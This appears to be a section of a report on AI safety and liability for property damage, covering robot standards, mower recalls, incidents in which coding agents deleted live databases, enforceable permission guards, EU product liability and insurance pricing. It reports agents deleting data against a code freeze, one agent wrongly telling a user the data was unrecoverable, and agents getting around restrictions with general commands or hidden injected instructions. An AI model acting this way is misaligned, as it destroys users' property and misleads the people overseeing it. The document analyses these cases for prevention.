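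The Omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a *safety component*. The definition includes any component whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission's draft guidelines, published two months earlier, count property loss or damage as harm. They give the example of a vision system that stops a factory robot when someone enters its work area. Most AI in smart home appliances would not qualify, because its failure is more likely to cause inconvenience than danger.

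The AI Act protects property less than its definition of a safety component suggests. To be high-risk, an AI system must also belong to a product for which the law requires an outside assessment or an equivalent check. The Machinery Regulation requires this for learned systems that ensure safety functions, and it describes risk in terms of injury. A network that keeps a mower out of the flower beds could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act and still not be high-risk. If the mower damaged the flower beds, the owner would have to rely on compensation.

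### Industrial robots, service robots and humanoids

Factories have traditionally kept people away from robots with fences. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also lets people and robots share a space under certain conditions. In one method, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot stops before that person can reach it. If the robot needs half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers up to 0.5 metres. The robot must therefore begin stopping when they are 1.3 metres apart, which means it would hardly ever move in a narrow kitchen.

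Another method limits the force of any contact, so the robot does not have to recognise people. Slowing a 60-kilogram robot from 1 metre per second to 0.3 cuts its kinetic energy from 30 joules to 2.7. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates an earlier specification's contact limits for different parts of the body. Researchers based those limits on tests with healthy adults, so the limits are a poor guide to what is safe for a toddler or a frail 85-year-old.

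ISO 13482, published in 2014, suits home-help robots better. It covers personal care robots, including those that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. It focuses on harm to people but also covers harm to domestic animals and property where appropriate, so a maker can list pets and glass cabinets among the things the robot must not hit. ISO has been working on a revision to cover service robots more generally.

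Humanoids don't fit either standard well, because a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, over 170 times the energy of the slow-moving robot. An emergency stop could therefore injure the person it is supposed to protect.

The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once they have stopped. It allows the power to stay on if the machine needs it and something monitors that the machine remains still. A humanoid could use this exception to stand still or kneel, but its balance software then becomes part of the safety function. If that software is a neural network, giving it an integrity level is as hard as giving one to the person detector. The regulation also requires that a power failure not create a hazard, so a flat battery must not make the robot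 fall on someone. An ISO group has been drafting a standard for robots that have to balance actively, ISO 25785-1, but it is for industrial robots, not household ones.

### Recalls of robot mowers

Incidents with household robots often have simple causes. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards issued a notice about several models of Honda's Miimo robot mower, which it classed as machinery. A sensor's shaft could stick after the mower repeatedly bumped into obstacles, and the mower could then fail to detect them. The office considered this a serious risk of injury.

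The Machinery Regulation already requires a protective device to stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting if one of its components fails. A stuck sensor did not reliably do either. An engineer who asked what would happen if the shaft jammed could have found the problem on paper and added a check that the shaft moves freely before each start.

Tests on new mowers could easily have missed the fault. Suppose a shaft typically sticks after 50,000 contacts. If the maker tests 1,000 new mowers with 100 contacts each, it will probably see no failures in 100,000 contacts, because no shaft has had time to wear. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000 contacts, but only for new mowers. Running ten mowers for 100,000 contacts each would probably reveal the fault. The regulation requires parts to withstand fatigue and wear, which this longer test would check.

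In April 2008, Kyodo America recalled about 530 LawnBott mowers, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC 2008). The blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and the gap at the side was wide enough for a foot to reach them. Under the Machinery Regulation, a protective device must keep people from reaching moving parts. A tester could have found both faults in minutes by lifting one mower and pushing a dummy foot under its edge.

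Other recalls concern fire, which can damage property as well as injure people. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 outdoor charging stations that could short-circuit when wet. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 pool cleaners with batteries that could overheat. Ordinary electrical tests address both faults, which an analysis of the robot's decisions would not have found.

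None of these four notices lists a learned component as the cause. That is weak evidence that such components are safe, because many robot mowers have used little or no machine learning. An investigator can also examine a stuck shaft, whereas if a camera mower runs over a cat because its network didn't recognise the animal, the owner may have only the injured cat as evidence. The data recording required by the Machinery Regulation could help, but the records are meant for proving compliance to national authorities, and the regulation gives the owner no right to see them.

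## Software agents, liability and insurance for damaged property

A software agent can delete files, spend money and change accounts. It consists of a language model and a program, called a *harness*, that carries out the commands the model chooses. The harness often runs with the user's permissions, which lets the agent destroy almost anything the user could.

### Two deleted databases and a $450,000 payment

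In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent still deleted his live database. An entry cited in *SNARE* (2026) gives the loss as the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

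The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack points out. Replit's chief executive offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, SFist (2025) reports. In October, Palmer (2025) of Replit announced that the company would keep deleted databases for seven days.

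In April 2026 an agent from the company Cursor was doing a routine job on a test copy of the system run by PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent ran into a problem with a password and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too. The hosting company, Railway, restored everything from separate backups within 30 minutes of contacting PocketOS's founder, but the disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

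In February 2026, a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for tokens worth about $320. The agent sent everything it had, which its operator valued at about $450,000 (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). Only the recipient can undo such a transfer, by choosing to send the money back.

The cause of a loss is sometimes disputed. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season and that the backup had also failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

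Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents with coding agents and found data loss in 31% of them and financial loss in 48. Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they quickly restored.

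### Why clean tests transfer badly

The delivery robot makes the same decision at every crossing, so its developer can describe the operating domain and sample from it. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list its situations in the same way, because one customer asks it to repair a server and another to renumber some pages, and each runs it on a computer with different files, programs and passwords. Few testers would have checked whether a page-numbering job could cause serious damage, but in November 2026 an agent given that job deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

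The damage also depends on what the agent can access. Cursor's agent could delete the database only because it found a *token*, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the computer. Suppose a developer gives an agent 3,000 repair tasks on clean computers and it destroys nothing. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such tasks is below one in 1,000. But if one customer in 100 has left a powerful token where the agent can find it, and the agent misuses such a token half the time, it will cause a loss in one task in 200. Even a million more tests on clean computers would not reveal this. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion with "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how AI models behave.

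A tester may also record a dangerous action as a success. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables from live systems while looking for bugs. The deletions did no harm because both tables were temporary and a developer intended to rebuild them, but nothing in the systems would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

Hua and colleagues had two models handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop. One model broke at least one company rule in 123 of 164 runs, the other in 151 of 163. A third, more advanced model broke a rule in only 8 of 60 office tasks. Because both the models and the tasks differed, it is hard to know what these figures imply for another model in, say, a law firm. The count of 8 is also uncertain, because three language models decided by majority vote which runs had broken a rule, and their labels differed from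 those of human reviewers on six of a sample of 30 office tasks. That 20% disagreement rate is higher than the 13% of office runs they labelled as violations.

Long jobs cause failures that short tests miss. When a conversation grows too long, the harness summarises it, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "wait for my approval". Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of lost instructions, and 38 in which the model still had the instruction but did not follow it. Attackers also cause failures by hiding instructions in web pages and documents that the agent reads. Because attackers can choose whatever works, past frequencies are weak evidence of how often this will happen.

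### Permissions, spending caps and undo

Developers can guarantee more about an agent's permissions than about the model's outputs. As with the guards on physical machines, a separate program checks each action before it takes effect. If the server doesn't accept the agent's token for a deletion, the deletion fails regardless of what the model outputs.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or a single project and environment. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. The guess would have been right if the token had covered only that system.

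The limit has to apply to the effect of an action rather than to particular commands, because different commands can have the same effect. An agent that cannot use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent got around a restriction by using general system commands. Asking the user to approve every command is a poor substitute, because some users get hundreds of requests in a session. In 80 reports, the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

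A spending cap limits the loss directly, but it must apply to total spending. With a cap of $100 per payment, an agent that makes 1,000 payments can spend $100,000. If two agents share a total budget of $100 and both check it before either has paid, each can then pay $60, for a total of $120. The payment program must therefore reserve the money before it sends each payment, and handle one reservation at a time. It can then guarantee that spending never exceeds $100, provided the agents have no other way to pay.

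Software can also keep an agent's actions reversible for a while. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its interface for programs deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface for programs would also allow 48 hours to undo a deletion. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

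An undo period cannot reverse every harm. It cannot make a leaked password secret again, and restoring a database does not compensate the car-rental firms for a day without bookings.

### "Never deletes without a backup"

A developer can turn this rule into a specification. Whenever a file disappears or changes, a backup store that the agent cannot alter must hold an identical copy of the original for the next 30 days. The specification has to cover changes because, in the misuse reports, agents overwrote files even more often than they deleted them.

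A guard program can enforce the rule by copying the file to the store, checking that the copy is identical, and only then allowing the change. The proof is by induction on the agent's actions. The rule holds at the start because the agent has destroyed nothing. If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards, because the guard has either refused the action or saved the old version first. It therefore holds after any number of actions, however badly the model behaves.

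The proof assumes that every change goes through the guard and that the store works. The Swedish television case shows what happens when a backup fails. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that an action has no side effects beyond those in the model. The PocketOS deletion had such a side effect, because the command that removed the volume also made the volume's backups appear to vanish.

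Several research systems check rules of this kind. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets an agent act only if a policy written in the proof language Lean permits the action. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules, which a separate program enforces. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that another system, VeriGuard, uses a language model in each check to match the agent's data to the terms of the rule. If the model matches them incorrectly, a correct rule may be applied to the wrong file name.

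The guard can't guarantee that the agent never deletes anything the owner wants unless it blocks every deletion, and then the agent can't tidy up. Suppose two owners have identical files, have written identical messages, and ask the agent to tidy up. One still wants last year's drafts and the other doesn't. The guard can't tell the two cases apart, so if it permits the deletion, it is wrong for one of them. A developer can prove that the agent deletes only files the owner has approved by name, but an owner who is tired of approving things may approve the wrong file.

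### Compensation for lost data in the EU

A customer's claim currently depends mostly on the contract. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if it lost $450,000. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protection for purchases by agents "murky". Google's payment protocol for agents can document what each party saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says it does not help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

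EU countries must bring the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the supplier's servers. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker cannot limit this liability by contract.

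The directive covers a narrower set of losses than the recent incidents might suggest:

| What the system does, if a defect is the cause | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes family photographs that the owner can restore free of charge | Usually none for the data |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data have a professional use |
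| Deletes a professor's lecture notes | No, for the same reason |
| Books €5,000 of unwanted flights | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| Drives a household robot into the owner's glass cabinet | Yes, for the cabinet but not for the robot |

The directive protects data less than physical objects. It covers a laptop used for both work and family, but not files used for both. PocketOS and SaaStr would therefore have no claim under the directive for their databases.

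A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

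Test results can help either side. A developer's records support the claimant if they show that the agent deleted files in testing and the company released it anyway. A developer that kept no records has little evidence to rebut a presumption. A clean record helps the developer, but perhaps less than it expects. Suppose a defective version destroys files in one task in 1,000 and a sound version in one task in a million. One destroyed photo collection is 1,000 times more likely with the defective version. A defective version would pass 3,000 tests only 5% of the time, so a clean series of that length reduces the ratio to about 50 to 1. The developer would need about 6,900 clean tests, all representative of real use, to offset the one accident. Courts don't calculate like this, and they also have to decide what safety people may expect, but the example shows why a clean test record is a weak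 defence after an actual loss.

A maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Showing that its own tests missed the defect isn't enough, and countries may restrict this defence. Nor can a maker escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later, if it came from an update that the maker controlled.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

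American law usually separates negligence from product liability. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake that costs $100,000, mistakes cost an average of $10 per deletion, and a company that could have prevented them for ten cents per deletion looks careless. In a design defect case, the question is whether the product itself was unreasonably dangerous, although in practice the two kinds of case share much of the same evidence.

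In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered both a driver's conduct and his car's design in a case about a fatal crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

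McGee committed ordinary negligence, since he was not watching the road. The case against Tesla concerned the car's design and the company's warnings. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that he alone was to blame. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

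Tests inside the intended operating domain would not have addressed this claim, which concerned a road outside that domain. A specialist working for the plaintiffs also recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. Under the EU directive, a company that fails to disclose such data risks having its product presumed defective.

The verdict is a limited guide to cases about software agents, because Autopilot required an attentive driver and the damages were for a death and an injury. American courts often reject product-liability claims for purely financial losses, which leaves a business to claim under its contract, up to the contract's cap. California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face may clarify some of this, but no court has decided it. Meanwhile, as PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026),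 a company attacked this way pays for the clean-up.

### Swiss Re's study of Waymo claims

Insurers have to price this uncertainty. They start by multiplying the expected number of claims by their average cost, then add an amount for expenses, profit and the chance of a year with unusually high claims.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims for damaged property and two for injuries. These were 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

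The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. If Waymo's claims vary only by chance and the human figures are exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 77% to 95% for property claims and 71% to 99% for injury claims, so the advantage is large even at the lower bounds. Claims are the right measure for insurers, who pay them, but a less complete measure of harm, because some people with a scratched bumper never claim. The study was conducted jointly with Waymo, so it isn't independent of the company.

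An insurer's costs can be high even when claims are rare. At 0.36 property claims per million miles, and assuming $20,000 per claim, an insurer would expect to pay about $7,000 per million miles, or less than a cent a mile. A single judgment the size of Tesla's would cost $243 million. If Waymo had faced no such judgment in its 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 90 million miles. Such judgments alone could therefore cost up to $2.69 a mile. An insurer has to use data from other industries, or its own judgment, to decide where to set the price between those figures.

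### Setting a price in a new city

Insurers often combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. They give the customer's record a weight

Z = w/(w + K),

where w is the amount of experience, here in miles, and K depends on how much the underlying rates vary between cities compared with chance variation within each city. The rest of the weight, 1 − Z, goes to the average. Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles:

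| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The overall average is 5.59. Austin's own rate is almost twice that, but the fleet has driven so few miles there that the estimate for Austin rises only to 6.12. The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far the fleet must drive in a city before that city's own record counts for half of its estimate.

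A new city has no record, so Z, the weight given to a city's own record, is zero. Jang therefore gives more weight to cities with similar streets, junctions and numbers of pedestrians. The model's 95% intervals, in crashes per million miles, are 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom, so if the premium depended only on this rate, an insurer could defend charging Miami's fleet either $1,000 or $250,000 for the same cover. After a million miles with no crashes, the model's central estimate for Miami would fall from 0.68 to 0.30. Three crashes over the same distance would raise it to 2.13.

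The central estimates, between 0.7 and 1.2, also look too low, since no existing city has a rate below 2.9. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes raises the rate roughly sixfold, which would explain most of the difference. An insurer that used the published estimates directly could charge far too little. The figures also count every reported crash, but liability claims are about 13 times rarer.

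The risk from a software update is harder to price than the risk from operating in a new city. Public data distinguish only three software versions, so Jang could not estimate the effect of each update. The fleet's operator may have the data to do so, and an insurer could require access to that data as a condition of cover.

### AI exclusions

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses since January 2026 that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

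Ordinary insurance may not cover deleted data even without such a clause. Standard American business liability policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so a wiped database isn't property damage. Cyber insurance may pay for the data, but some policies pay only after a break-in, and the PocketOS agent used a valid token. A company should therefore read both policies before giving an agent access to its records. Since 2018, Munich Re, another reinsurer, has sold specialised policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than its supplier promised.

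Hua and colleagues propose a kind of insurance for agents. The supplier promises that its agent will follow certain checkable rules, such as paying only approved merchants, and deposits money with an automatic payment program. A user who thinks the agent has broken a rule files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the supplier fails to produce the log within three days, the user gets paid, much as missing evidence counts against a manufacturer in the EU.

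In tests, the method detected at least one violation in 64% of the runs that contained any, and in 80% when agents kept better records. It raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without violations. It can only check what the log contains. If an agent runs a general system command, the verifier can establish whether the user approved it but not which files the command deleted. The payment is a fixed amount, which may be much larger or smaller than the loss.

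### Insurance in place of prior proof

Some people would let insurers do much of the work of safety regulators. They argue that if every operator had to carry liability insurance, insurers would inspect the systems, charge more for dangerous ones and refuse to cover the worst, because they would have to pay the claims. Boiler insurance is one precedent. American insurers have employed boiler inspectors since the nineteenth century, and boilers became much safer, though better engineering and legal codes also contributed.

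The argument is strongest for a fleet like Waymo's, which has millions of miles and frequent small claims, so an insurer can adjust the premium to match its record. It is weaker before release, when the insurer has no claims to study and needs the same tests, simulations and proofs as a regulator. The intervals for new cities show how much the insurer would have to guess without that evidence. An insurer also needs only a premium that covers its expected payments, and a profitable operator might be willing to pay that premium for a rather dangerous fleet.

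Insurers respond to harm that leads to claims. The Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses in Austin hurt nobody, so claims records would not have revealed the fault. If neither product-liability rules nor the supplier's contract covers damage to a business's database, the business bears the loss, and the supplier's insurer has no reason to charge the supplier for that risk.

Shared software is also hard to insure because insurance works best when losses are independent, and one fault can affect every user. Suppose 10,000 firms use an agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never have to pay more than $13 million in a year. If they all come from a single faulty update that hits every firm at once, the expected cost is the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes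 $1 billion. An insurer that cannot pay this goes bankrupt, and most of the firms get little. The proposal by Hua and colleagues has the same weakness. In their example, the deposit is ten times the payment for one claim, so if an update broke the promise for 1,000 users, ten would get their money and the rest would have to wait for the supplier to add to the deposit.

Enforced limits make this risk much easier to insure. If a payment program guarantees that no agent can spend more than $500 of a firm's money, the worst possible spending loss for all 10,000 firms is $5 million, even if every agent fails on the same day. The insurer can set that sum aside without knowing how often the agents fail. It still needs evidence that the cap works, but the payment program is small enough for engineers to test and prove correct. A supplier could reasonably release such an agent with insurance but no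 proven failure rate. Nobody can set a comparable limit on the harm from one driverless taxi crash, which may include deaths that compensation cannot undo.
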